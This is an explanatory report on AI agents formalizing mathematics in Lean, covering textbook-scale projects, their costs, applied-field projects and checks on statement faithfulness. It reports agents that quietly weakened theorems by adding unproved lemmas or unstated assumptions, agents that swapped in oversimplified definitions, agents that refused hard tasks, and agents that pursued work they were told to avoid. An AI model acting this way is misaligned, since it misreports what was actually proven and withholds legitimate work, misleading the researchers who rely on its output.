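Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow, and the Riemann hypothesis had none. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib's statement of it, slightly reformatted, is very short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
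```

The Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The Lean statement also requires s ≠ 1, because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it a value there.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for the step that does not work for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial steps after that. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files according to Techno-Science's *An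 AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

The Lean community still needed only a day to confirm that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

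Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but people had to judge the definition above and the definition of the zeta function behind it, which they had done earlier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how that theory was built for Mathlib and how the two wrote the formal statement of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had since vetted the statement.

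### What applied mathematics lacks

Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have short statements that use only definitions people already trusted. This gave the AI systems a lot of freedom in how they defined everything else, because no one had to check those other definitions to trust the result. The Fermat code defines modular curves and many other advanced objects, but the theorem itself mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers. If an agent had defined a modular curve wrongly, either some later step would have failed or the proof would have gone through anyway, and in that case the theorem about natural numbers would still be true.

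In applied mathematics, a theorem's statement often depends on new definitions. The barrier theorem is about solutions of a stochastic equation, and the Lean definitions of a solution and of the stochastic integral are in Coelho's finance library, outside Mathlib. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to check these definitions, including whether "solution" means a process with actual paths or only an L² class.

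The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem had also been fixed for over 350 years, so an agent could not make its task easier by changing it. A safety theorem for a particular drone needs a new statement, which has to include the drone's equations of motion, its controller, the noise and the unsafe states, and may run to hundreds of lines. Mathlib has no trusted version for a tool to compare it with.

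Applied mathematics has many well-defined theorems, and AI can prove difficult ones. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. Much of the theory behind the barrier theorem also has textbook proofs. Once people agree on the definitions, they can give agents the general version of Itô's formula as a fixed goal, much as Anthropic did with Fermat's Last Theorem.

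They would have to ask for the general version, though. Agents that only have to prove one drone safe can stop at whatever special case of Itô's formula their proof needs, as the Fermat agents did with Ribet's theorem. A team with a different drone may then have to formalize the formula again.

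## AI formalization of whole textbooks, and its price

A textbook gives AI agents a broader goal than a single theorem does. It has hundreds of definitions and theorems, usually stated in a form that later readers can reuse. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) therefore argues that AI should formalize textbooks before new research, since working directly from research often produces narrow definitions made for a single theorem. Several groups have tried formalizing textbooks with AI, and their results are the closest test so far of whether AI can fill library gaps in bulk.

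### How RepoProver works

Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built RepoProver and used it on Darij Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics (the use of algebra to solve counting problems). In one week, about 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 turned more than 500 pages into roughly 130,000 lines of Lean with 5,900 declarations (named definitions and theorems). The agents formalized all 340 of the definitions and theorems that an AI model had selected as important targets.

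The system copies the way software companies organize programmers. All the code is in one shared repository, managed by git, a program that records every change and lets many people work on separate copies of the same files. A theorem goes through four steps:

1. A sketcher agent reads a chapter and writes its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
2. A prover agent takes an unproved theorem and works on it in its own copy of the repository. If the statement looks wrong or a helper lemma is missing, the agent can fix the problem or report it.
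3. The prover submits its changes, typically around 100 lines, and two reviewer agents read them. One compares the statements with the book. The other looks at naming, documentation and how easy the code will be to reuse. Either can ask for changes, up to ten times, or reject the submission outright.
4. Approved changes join a queue. The system merges them into the main version one at a time, and only if the whole project still compiles.

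Agents report problems in issues, which are short text files in the same repository. A maintainer agent tries to resolve each issue it takes, sometimes by reorganizing as many as 14 files at once. A few other agents close outdated issues, look for duplicated code and track progress on the targets.

| Agents | Number started | Share of input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sketchers | 85 | under 0.1% |
| Provers | 8,704 | 30% |
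| Maintainers | 6,467 | 54% |
| Reviewers | 13,602 | 6% |
| All others | 1,188 | 10% |

Input tokens measure how much text the agents read. The detailed logs miss the first hours of the run, so the sketchers' measured share is probably too low. Maintainers also finished some proofs, but much of their work was repair and reorganization, and they used far more computing than the provers.

The book suited the system well because it builds on mathematics that Mathlib already has, most of its own content is missing from Mathlib, and Grinberg gives complete proofs. The barrier theorem would be a harder test because several layers of the mathematics it depends on are missing from Mathlib too.

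### Duplicate and broken definitions

Definitions caused the worst trouble. In three chapters, agents separately defined N-partitions, which are lists of N whole numbers in which no number is larger than the one before it. The three definitions were equivalent, but Lean treats them as different types, so a lemma about one does not automatically apply to the others. An agent then wrote a fourth definition for all the chapters to share, and two of them switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

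Both definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing the numbers in certain grids, were wrong. The book takes five pages to define the involution and show that it works. One definition left out a step that matches entries, and the other did the matching but then chose the wrong entries. Prover agents proved the lemmas that held for the broken definitions. When a lemma was false, they wrote counterexamples and filed issues, but they could not work out how to repair the definition.

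Gloeckle and colleagues stopped the run a few times and had separate agents write a detailed report on what was blocking each remaining target, sometimes pushing them to look deeper. They also adjusted the agents' instructions and roles a handful of times. They call this human input negligible, and they deliberately did not study the mathematics. Still, the reports gave the agents an overview of the project that they had failed to produce on their own.

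Agents also wasted effort on theorems that the book only cites, although they were instructed to leave those alone. For example, they began to develop a large piece of theory to prove Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings, which the book mentions. The merge queue also caused delays, because the main version kept changing while submissions waited, and agents then had to redo their work. When the researchers required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, some explained why they couldn't proceed and did little else. About half of the input tokens went to agents cut off by restarts or technical failures, and a fifth went to agents whose changes reached the main version.

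### One agent, two stages or a graph of tasks

A much simpler design can also produce a lot of code. Josef Urban ran a single coding agent on the opening chapters of Munkres's *Topology*, an undergraduate textbook, and got 130,000 lines in two weeks. He used a proof assistant called Megalodon, so the line count isn't comparable with RepoProver's. Using a single agent avoids conflicts between agents, but Gloeckle and colleagues argue that it would take too long on larger projects.

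*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates statements from proofs more strictly than RepoProver does. The system first goes through a text in order, writes every definition and theorem statement, and repairs them until the project compiles with `sorry` in place of the proofs. It then freezes the statements and fills in the proofs, keeping an edit only if Lean reports fewer errors, or the same number of errors and fewer uses of `sorry`. In about three weeks it converted 479 pages: 312 of real analysis, 140 of convex analysis and 27 from research papers. The result has 153,853 lines and 4,116 declarations, with no `sorry` left.

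The rule for accepting edits can't detect an unfaithful definition, and it can block a useful reorganization if its first step breaks something. M2F's task was easier than RepoProver's in one respect, because Mathlib already covers much of the analysis in these texts.

Rammal and colleagues, largely the same group at Meta, then formalized 26 open-access textbooks and lecture notes with a new system, AutoformBot. They call the resulting code Atlas. In AutoformBot, a planning agent reads the book and draws up a graph of tasks, so workers receive only tasks whose prerequisites are finished. RepoProver had no such graph and kept sending agents to tasks that were still blocked. When a worker fails, another agent writes a guide to what went wrong, which the next worker must read before starting. After each merge, three AI judges score the affected targets from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness to the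 book, one for the integrity of the proof and one for code quality. A target needs at least 3 from each judge to pass.

Rammal and colleagues tested these parts on a small book with 39 targets. The full system completed 77% of them. With the same token budget, it completed 57% without the failure guides and 51% without the agent that gets the targets judged after each merge. The choice of model made a larger difference. With twice that budget and one worker per task, the system completed 92% of the targets with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

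Atlas has over 45,000 declarations and about 484,000 lines. The agents completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%, and did not finish any of the books. They completed 99% of the targets in real analysis but only 40% in a course on representations of Lie groups. Rammal and colleagues stopped work on each book when further successes began to require exponentially more computing.

The agents were least reliable where the library gaps were largest. The hardest statements often needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book contained. Some worker agents refused tasks that required a lot of missing groundwork, such as differential forms on manifolds, arguing that they were too difficult. Others replaced a complicated object like a manifold with an oversimplified definition, which affected every theorem that used it.

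### The Stacks Project

The largest text AI has formalized is the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that hundreds of mathematicians have written since 2005. The startup Axiom Math reported in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (November 2026) that the Lean version covers the entire work in about 16 million lines. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib. The original is about 7,654 pages long, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

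The original was unusually well prepared for this because every theorem has a proof, every assumption is explicit, and each step cites the results it uses by a permanent four-character tag. Its human authors had in effect already worked out the dependency graph that AutoformBot's planning agent has to construct. Axiom trained its own models for mathematics and let the agents find many of their own tasks within a loose hierarchy. Mehta reports that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught the agents good style.

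Axiom Math has released the whole text in Lean before people have finished reviewing it, and has divided the library into two parts. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the original and brought up to Mathlib's standards. StacksFrontier contains AI-written code that has not had this review. Lean's kernel checks the proofs in both. Axiom invites volunteers to review code and move it from StacksFrontier to StacksCore, under the supervision of four maintainers, and hopes that Mathlib will eventually take as much of it as is reasonable.

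### What the computing cost

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that RepoProver's run cost about $100,000. The agents read 83 billion input tokens and wrote 561 million output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the prices their totals imply, this would have cost $430,000. The real bill was lower because an agent rereads its earlier conversation at every turn, and rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price.

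The logs did not record how much text was stored, so the researchers estimated the saving from the average length of a conversation. Suppose a conversation has T turns and each turn adds the same amount of text. By their assumptions, storage then reduces the input bill to this fraction of the full price:

0.1 + 6/(T + 1).

The 0.1 is the price of rereading, and the second term is the cost of reading and storing each new piece of text once. The average conversation had about 55 turns, so the fraction is 0.21, which reduces the input bill from $416,000 to about $86,000. Output adds $14,000, for a total of $100,000. Applying the formula separately to each type of agent gives about $91,000, so the estimate is reasonably robust.

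Rammal and colleagues report that Atlas used tokens that cost as much as 183 billion ordinary input tokens. At $5 per million, this comes to about $916,000.

| | RepoProver | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $100,000 | $916,000 |
| Per page | $200 | $224 |
| Per completed target | $294 | $321 |
| Per declaration | $17 | $20 |
| Per line | $0.77 | $1.89 |

The prices per page and per target are very close. The line counts may not be comparable, since Atlas's count leaves out comments and blank lines. But the figures behind the averages vary greatly between subjects, as some of the Atlas books show.

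| Atlas book | Targets completed | Cost per completed target |
|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | $17 |
| High-dimensional statistics | 65 of 73 | $75 |
| Introduction to partial differential equations | 86 of 105 | $173 |
| Theory of probability | 84 of 100 | $191 |
| Differential analysis | 88 of 113 | $667 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 74 of 185 | $3,066 |

A completed target cost about 180 times as much in the Lie groups course as in real analysis, much of which Mathlib already has. The targets the agents did not complete would presumably have cost even more. An average price per page is therefore a poor forecast of the cost of filling a particular gap, and is likely to be too low when the gap is deep. The figures for probability and partial differential equations are encouraging for applied mathematics, but both books are course notes, and the more specialised theory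 behind a safety proof may cost more.

Prices per line and per page also give very different forecasts for other projects. Formalizing the Stacks Project would have cost $1.5 million at RepoProver's price per page, but $12 million at its price per line. The estimates differ because the Stacks formalization has about 2,100 lines for every page of the original, eight times as many as RepoProver's.

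Documented figures for human effort are scarcer. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days to weeks, even when the proof assistant already contains all the concepts. At three days a page, 500 pages would take one person 1,500 working days, or about seven years. To match RepoProver's $200 a page, that person would have to work for $67 a day. Van Doorn's figure is a rule of thumb, and some pages contain no proofs, but even at one day a page, an expert paid $300 a day would cost more than the computing.

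Gloeckle and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their cost approaches a human team's and may be lower. Rammal and colleagues estimate that Atlas cost less per line than expert work but acknowledge that experts write better Lean code.

The computing will probably get cheaper. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that fixing the waste in their system would cut its cost by a factor of 3 to 10, even without better models. RepoProver used about 4,300 output tokens per finished line. The Fermat run in August used about 460, although much of its code is repetitive. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that formalizing the shared foundations of modern research would take 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion, or $10 million to $100 million with a tenfold saving.

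### Why a library can stay expensive

These prices cover only computing. They exclude the salaries of the people who built the systems and most of the human work needed to turn the code into a library. Atlas consists of 26 separate projects that build on Mathlib but not on each other. If two of the books need a concept that Mathlib lacks, each can end up with its own definition, as happened with N-partitions inside a single book. Mathematicians who reviewed one of the Atlas books found most of the code solid but somewhat inconvenient to use. The code also compiled only with an older version of Lean.

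In March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues wrote that computing and capital were replacing human labour and expert knowledge as the limit on large-scale formalization. Two months later, Rammal and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, wrote that people were still needed to choose and order the books and reconcile their conventions. They expected people to play a key role in making Atlas uniform enough to extend Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts are more worried. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

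A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. Suppose that a share p of a library's original cost was for work that AI makes s times cheaper, and that the rest costs the same as before. The fraction of the cost that remains is

(1 − p) + p/s.

If p = 0.8 and s = 100, this is 0.2 + 0.008, or about 21%. The library becomes roughly five times cheaper, although most of the work becomes a hundred times cheaper. Even free proofs would leave 20% of the cost. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, and use it to find how much faster a whole program can run when only part of it is sped up.

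| Share p that AI makes cheaper | Cost left if s = 10 | Cost left if s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 80% | 28% | 21% |
| 95% | 15% | 6% |
| 99% | 11% | 2% |

Once s is large, the result depends almost entirely on p, and 0.8 is only an assumption. Measuring p requires knowing how a library's cost was split among jobs such as proving, choosing definitions and reviewing before AI took over the writing. We can't work out that split from the six years that the odd order theorem took. The library would also have to meet a definite standard, such as acceptance into Mathlib, because otherwise a project can look cheap by leaving out the expensive jobs.

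Current projects could show how much time the remaining human work takes. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) analyse where people intervened in a project that began with little of the necessary geometry in reusable form. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system for research papers whose developers corrected its 110,910-line collection by hand before releasing it. Records of the hours spent on such corrections would be useful evidence, as would a log of how long Axiom's reviewers spend on each result they move from StacksFrontier to StacksCore.

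The work that AI doesn't make cheaper may also grow. If AI writes so much code that reviewing and organizing it costs twice as much as before, the total cost in the example with p = 0.8 is 41% of the original instead of 21%. RepoProver merged more than 3,000 contributions in a week, about twice as many as were waiting for review in Mathlib in 2025. A person who spent ten minutes on each of RepoProver's 5,900 declarations would need almost 1,000 hours to read them. At $100 an hour, this would cost about as much as the computing did.

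AI reviewers could do some of this reading, which would raise p. RepoProver's reviewers were cheap, using only 6% of the input tokens. But they had to approve every change, and they approved both wrong definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution.

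## Attempts in physics, finance and other applied fields

The people who ran the textbook projects mostly had little involvement in the mathematics. In applied fields, the people directing the AI have usually been researchers formalizing work from their own subject, which often used concepts that Mathlib lacked. Several of them wrote no Lean.

### A plasma theorem that Mathlib could not state

Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, used AI to prove a result about plasmas, which are gases of charged particles. If a plasma in a steady state follows a standard set of equations, its particles have the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, its electric field is zero and its magnetic field is constant. Mathlib lacked the concepts needed to state this result. It had no definition of the operator that describes collisions between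 particles, and no way to differentiate functions on a torus, which here means a box where anything that leaves through one side comes back in through the opposite side.

Gemini DeepThink, a reasoning model from Google, wrote the proof in ordinary language, and Ilin checked it by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the Lean and sent individual lemmas to Aristotle, an automated prover from Harmonic. The project took ten days and produced 10,445 lines, about half of them groundwork.

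Ilin paid $200 for a subscription. At the prices developers pay per token, the computing would have cost about $6,300, or 60 cents a line, which is close to RepoProver's 77 cents. Ilin also spent about 50 hours supervising. At $100 an hour, that expert time would add $5,000, almost as much as the computing.

Ilin repeatedly had to stop Claude Code from weakening the theorem. When it couldn't prove a lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. Lean accepted this, and by the fourth day the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin told the agent to write `sorry` instead, so the gaps stayed visible. The finished theorem has 12 assumptions. Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 statements it received and caught a different kind of error by disproving 28, including some estimates that are false for the electric force between particles.

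When Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, found a mistake in the only line he had checked. The theorem required the distribution of particles to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Ilin had intended only smoothness, a weaker condition, but the agent chose a symbol that means "analytic" in Mathlib. Neither Ilin nor the AI had noticed the mistake in ten days. It was easy to fix, and the corrected theorem covers more cases because it assumes only two or three derivatives. At Gouëzel's suggestion, Ilin also proved that at least one plasma meets all 12 assumptions. Ilin acknowledges that other definitions in the project could contain similar mistakes, since no expert has audited them all.

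In a similar project in quantum field theory, Douglas, Hoback, Mei and Nissim chose the definitions and the strategy, and coding assistants helped them formalize the simplest field in four dimensions. According to *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), their first release openly assumed three classical theorems, and the project has since replaced those assumptions with proofs.

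### A finance library and a theorem about no market

Coelho's finance library had a better starting point because it could build on Mathlib and the BrownianMotion package, although earlier formal work on finance consisted of separate projects on single models. Coelho used Claude Code as an assistant, and the library grew from 330 catalogued results to 804 in a few months of 2026. Coelho does not report the cost or working hours.

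Each result in the catalogue has a label showing how much of the textbook claim it proves. The catalogue lists 766 results with full proofs in Lean, 18 that restate theorems from Mathlib or the BrownianMotion package, and 20 that prove less than their names suggest. Of those 20, 11 assume the conclusion they are supposed to prove.

The worst mistake was in a well-known theorem about options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In a simple model, the share price moves up or down n times before the contract ends. As n grows, the option's price in this model approaches the Black–Scholes price. An earlier version of Coelho's paper reported that Lean had checked this theorem from end to end. The Lean version assumed that for every n, including 0, the model offers no way to make a profit without risk. Each step lasts T/n, where T is the length of the contract. Lean sets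 T/0 to 0, which makes the assumption fail at n = 0, so no market satisfied it and the theorem was vacuous.

The theorem passed all of the library's automatic checks, which look for `sorry`, extra axioms and several kinds of shortcut. Nobody noticed the problem until somebody read the statement. Coelho fixed it by starting from n = 1 and adding a proof that the assumption can hold.

Coelho also had to deal with duplicates. Before the November release, an audit of the library removed about sixty parallel developments, including five definitions of the sum that approximates a stochastic integral.

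### Research papers in economics and quantum computing

In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) tried to make formalization available to researchers who don't know Lean. The library covers the field where economics and computer science overlap, which includes auctions, voting and the matching of students to colleges. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a paper and writes its definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean. If a lemma looks useful for other papers, the agent moves it into a shared library.

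By July 2026 the agents had formalized 20 papers fully and four partly. Garg had co-written 14 of the 20, and the rest were well-known works such as Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching. By Garg's line counts, the papers take up 986,391 lines and the shared library about 146,000 more. The first 13 papers and about five more in progress used tokens worth about $16,400, or roughly $900 to $1,300 a paper. Garg didn't pay this, because OpenAI provided a free subscription.

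The workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements in a short file, so that people can compare them with the original without reading the proofs. A dashboard shows the two versions side by side. AI models also check each statement. One translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without access to the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that these models may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

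People have hardly used the dashboard. By the counts in Garg's table, they had reviewed 10 of the 865 statements in total, all in one paper. Most of the library's intended users can't read Lean well enough to review the statements. Garg admits, for example, to being unable to tell whether the Lean code correctly defines Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options with uncertain rewards.

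The agents found small errors in the published papers, none of them fatal. One bound was missing a factor of 2, and a theorem about ratings needed the assumption that the probability of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1.

Ren, Li and Qi (2026), in *MerLean*, fully automated the writing stage. Their system, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, turned 114 statements from three quantum computing papers into 2,050 Lean declarations in under 42 hours, averaging 18 minutes per definition and 40 minutes per theorem. It then translated the code back into ordinary mathematics for experts to review.

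If a statement still fails after 30 attempts, MerLean turns the part that is blocking it into a clearly marked axiom. It did this for four of the 44 statements when formalizing a paper on quantum error-correcting codes. Mathlib lacked some of the algebra they needed, including a suitable version of the Künneth formula, which gives certain properties of a product of two spaces from those of each space. The original paper cites these theorems without proof, so the agent had no argument to follow.

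### Errors in the definitions people supplied

In another of the three papers, one lemma kept ending up as an axiom for a different reason. The author had left a condition unstated, which made a definition ambiguous. Ren and colleagues noticed this in MerLean's translation, and after they corrected the text, the system proved everything.

A student at the University of Washington had the same experience with a paper on computer arithmetic. Rounding a number twice can give a different answer from rounding it once. For example, 1.46 rounds to 1, but rounding it first to 1.5 and then to a whole number gives 2. The student's paper had eight theorems about number formats and when double rounding is safe. In *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a post on the blog of the university's programming languages group (UW PLSE), the student describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize them.

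The agent proved the first few theorems in under an hour, but it had added assumptions to some of the others without saying so. When the student asked it to remove them, it eventually produced a counterexample. The paper had not fully specified a method called rounding to odd. The student fixed the definition, and the agent found a second counterexample, for formats with only one digit of precision. This time the theorem did need another assumption, though a weaker one than the agent had added. The job took nearly two workdays and more than 5,000 lines.

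In Ilin's project, the agent usually added assumptions because it had failed to prove them. Here, though, some of the added assumptions pointed to a real error in the paper. Lean can't distinguish these cases, and the student concluded that users need to know the subject well enough to recognize a bug.

*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes putting a probability theory textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems into Lean. An AI agent drafts the Lean version, and people check its meaning by hand. Mathlib already has much of this material, but in a very general form that students find hard to recognize, and "bridge" lemmas connect the textbook's definitions to Mathlib's. Mathlib lacked some of the material, such as the classical Riemann–Stieltjes integral.

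One draft defined the variance of a random variable without requiring the variance to be finite. The code compiled because Mathlib gives an integral the value 0 when it doesn't exist. A variable with infinite variance would therefore have had a variance of 0, the same as a constant. The agent also found that one of the book's theorems about integrals left out a necessary condition. The project is unfinished, and most of what remains is in the book's 107 examples and 134 problems.

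### Physlib and its two levels of review

Physlib is the Lean community's library for physics. It started as two projects, one on general physics and one on quantum information. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 207,000 lines in the reviewed parts of Physlib, less than a tenth of Mathlib. The maintainers review contributions to the core library for readability, reuse and fit, and every definition needs an explanation of the physics.

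Physicists can also contribute to PhyslibAlpha, which Physlib's maintainers created for large or AI-written contributions. In a single pass, a reviewer checks that the content is mainstream physics, seems reasonable, adds no axioms and is in the right place. When this code breaks, the maintainers record the breakage but don't promise to repair it. Physlib has seven maintainers and, unlike Mathlib, no organization that pays reviewers.

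Joseph Tooby-Smith, one of them, and two co-authors explain the reasons for this split in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026). They consider AI good at proving theorems that somebody has already stated, but weaker at choosing definitions and organizing a library. It puts results in the wrong place and proves lemmas that already exist. They argue that the hardest part in physics is often working out what to formalize, because papers mix definitions, approximations and interpretation. For example, an electromagnetic field can be formalized as a smooth function, a distribution (a more general object) or a connection (a geometric object), and each suits different problems.

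Work that used little AI has also been valuable. Tooby-Smith wrote about 1,600 lines to formalize a result about a model with two Higgs fields, and found that a widely cited 2006 paper had missed some edge cases.

### A benchmark for physics problems

In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models prove physics statements in Lean. Their benchmark has 200 problems from university textbooks and competitions. They also wrote PhysLib, a library of units and basic physical laws that is unrelated to the community's Physlib. Each model had 16 attempts at each problem, with or without their library.

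| Model | Solved without the library | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |

The two general-purpose models improved greatly when they had the library, while the specialised prover gained little. But it isn't clear that the library's physics content caused the improvement. In Josephson's discussion thread *PhysLib* (2025), ZhiKai Pong, a maintainer of the community library, suspected that the models had simply picked up better Lean commands from the code they were given.

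Pong also objected that formalizing arithmetic is not the same as formalizing physics. One problem, about a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge), gives the formula C = q/V as an assumption, so the model only has to put in the numbers. A proof with more physics would derive the proportionality of charge and voltage from the laws of electromagnetism. The scores are also from models that were already old by late 2026, and another participant in the thread thought the published examples were easy even for the models of November 2025.

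### Which gaps AI filled on request

AI wrote a large amount of missing mathematics in these projects, but people had usually settled the concepts beforehand.

| Project | Where the definitions came from | Missing mathematics that AI helped write | What remained assumed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma | Standard physics, with Ilin supervising the design | Collision operator, calculus on a torus | Nothing |
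| Finance | Textbooks and the BrownianMotion package | Stochastic integral, Itô's formula | 20 results weaker than their names |
| Economics | The papers | Equilibria with continuous probability | Parts of four papers |
| Quantum computing | The papers | Definitions and lemmas for the codes | Künneth formula and related algebra |
| Double rounding | The student's paper | Number formats and rounding rules | Nothing |
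| Probability | Shum's textbook | Riemann–Stieltjes integral | Examples and problems |

In these projects, AI had to express known concepts in Lean, which was difficult enough to cause the mistakes with analytic functions and infinite variance. None of the projects asked it to decide which concepts a field needs.

The remaining gaps may reflect limits on scope and budget rather than on what AI can do. Two of Garg's four unfinished papers need results from computational complexity (the theory of how hard problems are for computers), which Garg ruled out of scope. MerLean stopped after 30 attempts. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem a few months later proved much harder algebra than the Künneth formula, so a newer system with a larger budget could probably have filled that gap.

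### Whether anyone has reused the code

The clearest example of reuse is the BrownianMotion package, which Coelho's library builds on. About a sixth of the code in Coelho's library comes from two projects by Robert Martin, which answer questions that the library's survey had listed as open. One of them proves that the best time to cash in a certain kind of option follows a convex curve, and Martin had substantial help from AI. But both projects began outside the library, so they are better evidence that it can incorporate other people's work than that other people depend on it.

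EconCSLib's agents reuse their own code. Of the 24 paper formalizations, fourteen directly import the shared library's section on probability, though only three import the one on auctions. The formalization of the Gale and Shapley paper has only 388 lines of its own because most of what it uses is now in the shared library. This reuse took place within one project, where Garg could change the library or a paper's formalization whenever the two didn't fit.

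In plasma physics, at least two other formalizations followed Ilin's within six months. One derives the Vlasov equation, which describes how a plasma changes over time, from the motion of individual particles. Its write-up discusses Ilin's work as the closest comparison. The other is described in *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* (Bedrossian, 2026). Bedrossian chose a theorem about how electric fields in a plasma die away, partly to learn how to work with AI agents. If each project writes its own definitions, the field will end up with several small, incompatible libraries.

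Physlib is meant to prevent this. *Physics as Code* (2026) describes a particle physics project that put its definitions and basic lemmas directly into Physlib so that later projects can import them. So far, Physlib's contents are less interconnected than Mathlib's. Asher and Pellegrino found that 43% of Physlib's text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib and 61% in the AI-written Atlas. Physlib is much younger than Mathlib, which may explain part of the difference.

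Garg expects to rely on definitions that experts have checked. Bei and colleagues independently built another library for the same field, also called EconCSLib, in which a Lean expert writes the main definitions and statements and AI helps with the proofs. This library grows more slowly, but a reader has better reason to trust that terms such as "convex" are defined correctly. Garg hopes to import its definitions and to show Bei's group which concepts to add next, based on what new papers need.

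## Whether the formal statements match their sources

Gouëzel found the mistake in the plasma theorem in the only line he checked, and nobody knew that Coelho's option theorem was vacuous until somebody read its statement. Both problems were found by chance, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are. In 2026 several groups therefore compared whole projects with their sources, one statement at a time, mostly using AI models as judges.

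### Two implications

A formal statement is faithful if it and the source statement imply each other. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two questions.

| Does the formal statement imply the source? | Does the source imply the formal statement? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Stronger |
| No | Yes or no | Different |

A stronger theorem is acceptable because anyone who needs the original can derive it. For example, one textbook theorem is that constants C and D exist for which a certain error bound holds, and the Lean version gives formulas for C and D. An extra assumption makes a theorem weaker. The theorem "if m and n are even and m < n, then m + n is even" is true, but it doesn't cover 2 + 2, so it does not imply that the sum of any two even numbers is even.

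Some extra assumptions are legitimate, because textbooks often state an assumption once for a whole section. Meek and colleagues count the surrounding text as part of the source, so a Lean theorem can spell out such an assumption and still be faithful. Similarly, when one published theorem left out a condition that its proof relied on, the experts who checked the output of *Paper2Lean* accepted a Lean version that included it.

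The test is too easy to pass if taken literally. In logic, a true statement implies every other true statement, so "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test would check whether one statement follows from the other without being proved from scratch. Meek and colleagues therefore also require the two statements to be similar in meaning, which is a matter of judgment. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counts a Lean proof that two formal statements are equivalent only if each direction of the proof uses its hypothesis.

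A formal definition that is either stricter or looser than its source can weaken a theorem. If the Lean definition of a "stable" method is stricter than the book's, a theorem that concludes that a method is stable becomes stronger, but a theorem that assumes stability becomes weaker.

### Judging statements with AI models

In direct judging, an AI model reads the source passage and the Lean statement, but not the proof, and answers the two questions. This requires a good grasp of Lean's conventions. Because the source passage shows what the code is supposed to mean, the model may also miss places where the code means something else.

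Back-translation, which Garg also used, avoids that problem because one model translates the Lean code without seeing the source and another compares the two. But the translator can also make mistakes, or correct a flawed statement in its translation because it recognizes the theorem. *SemantEq* (2026) cites a study of competition problems in which a back-translation judge and human reviewers often disagreed.

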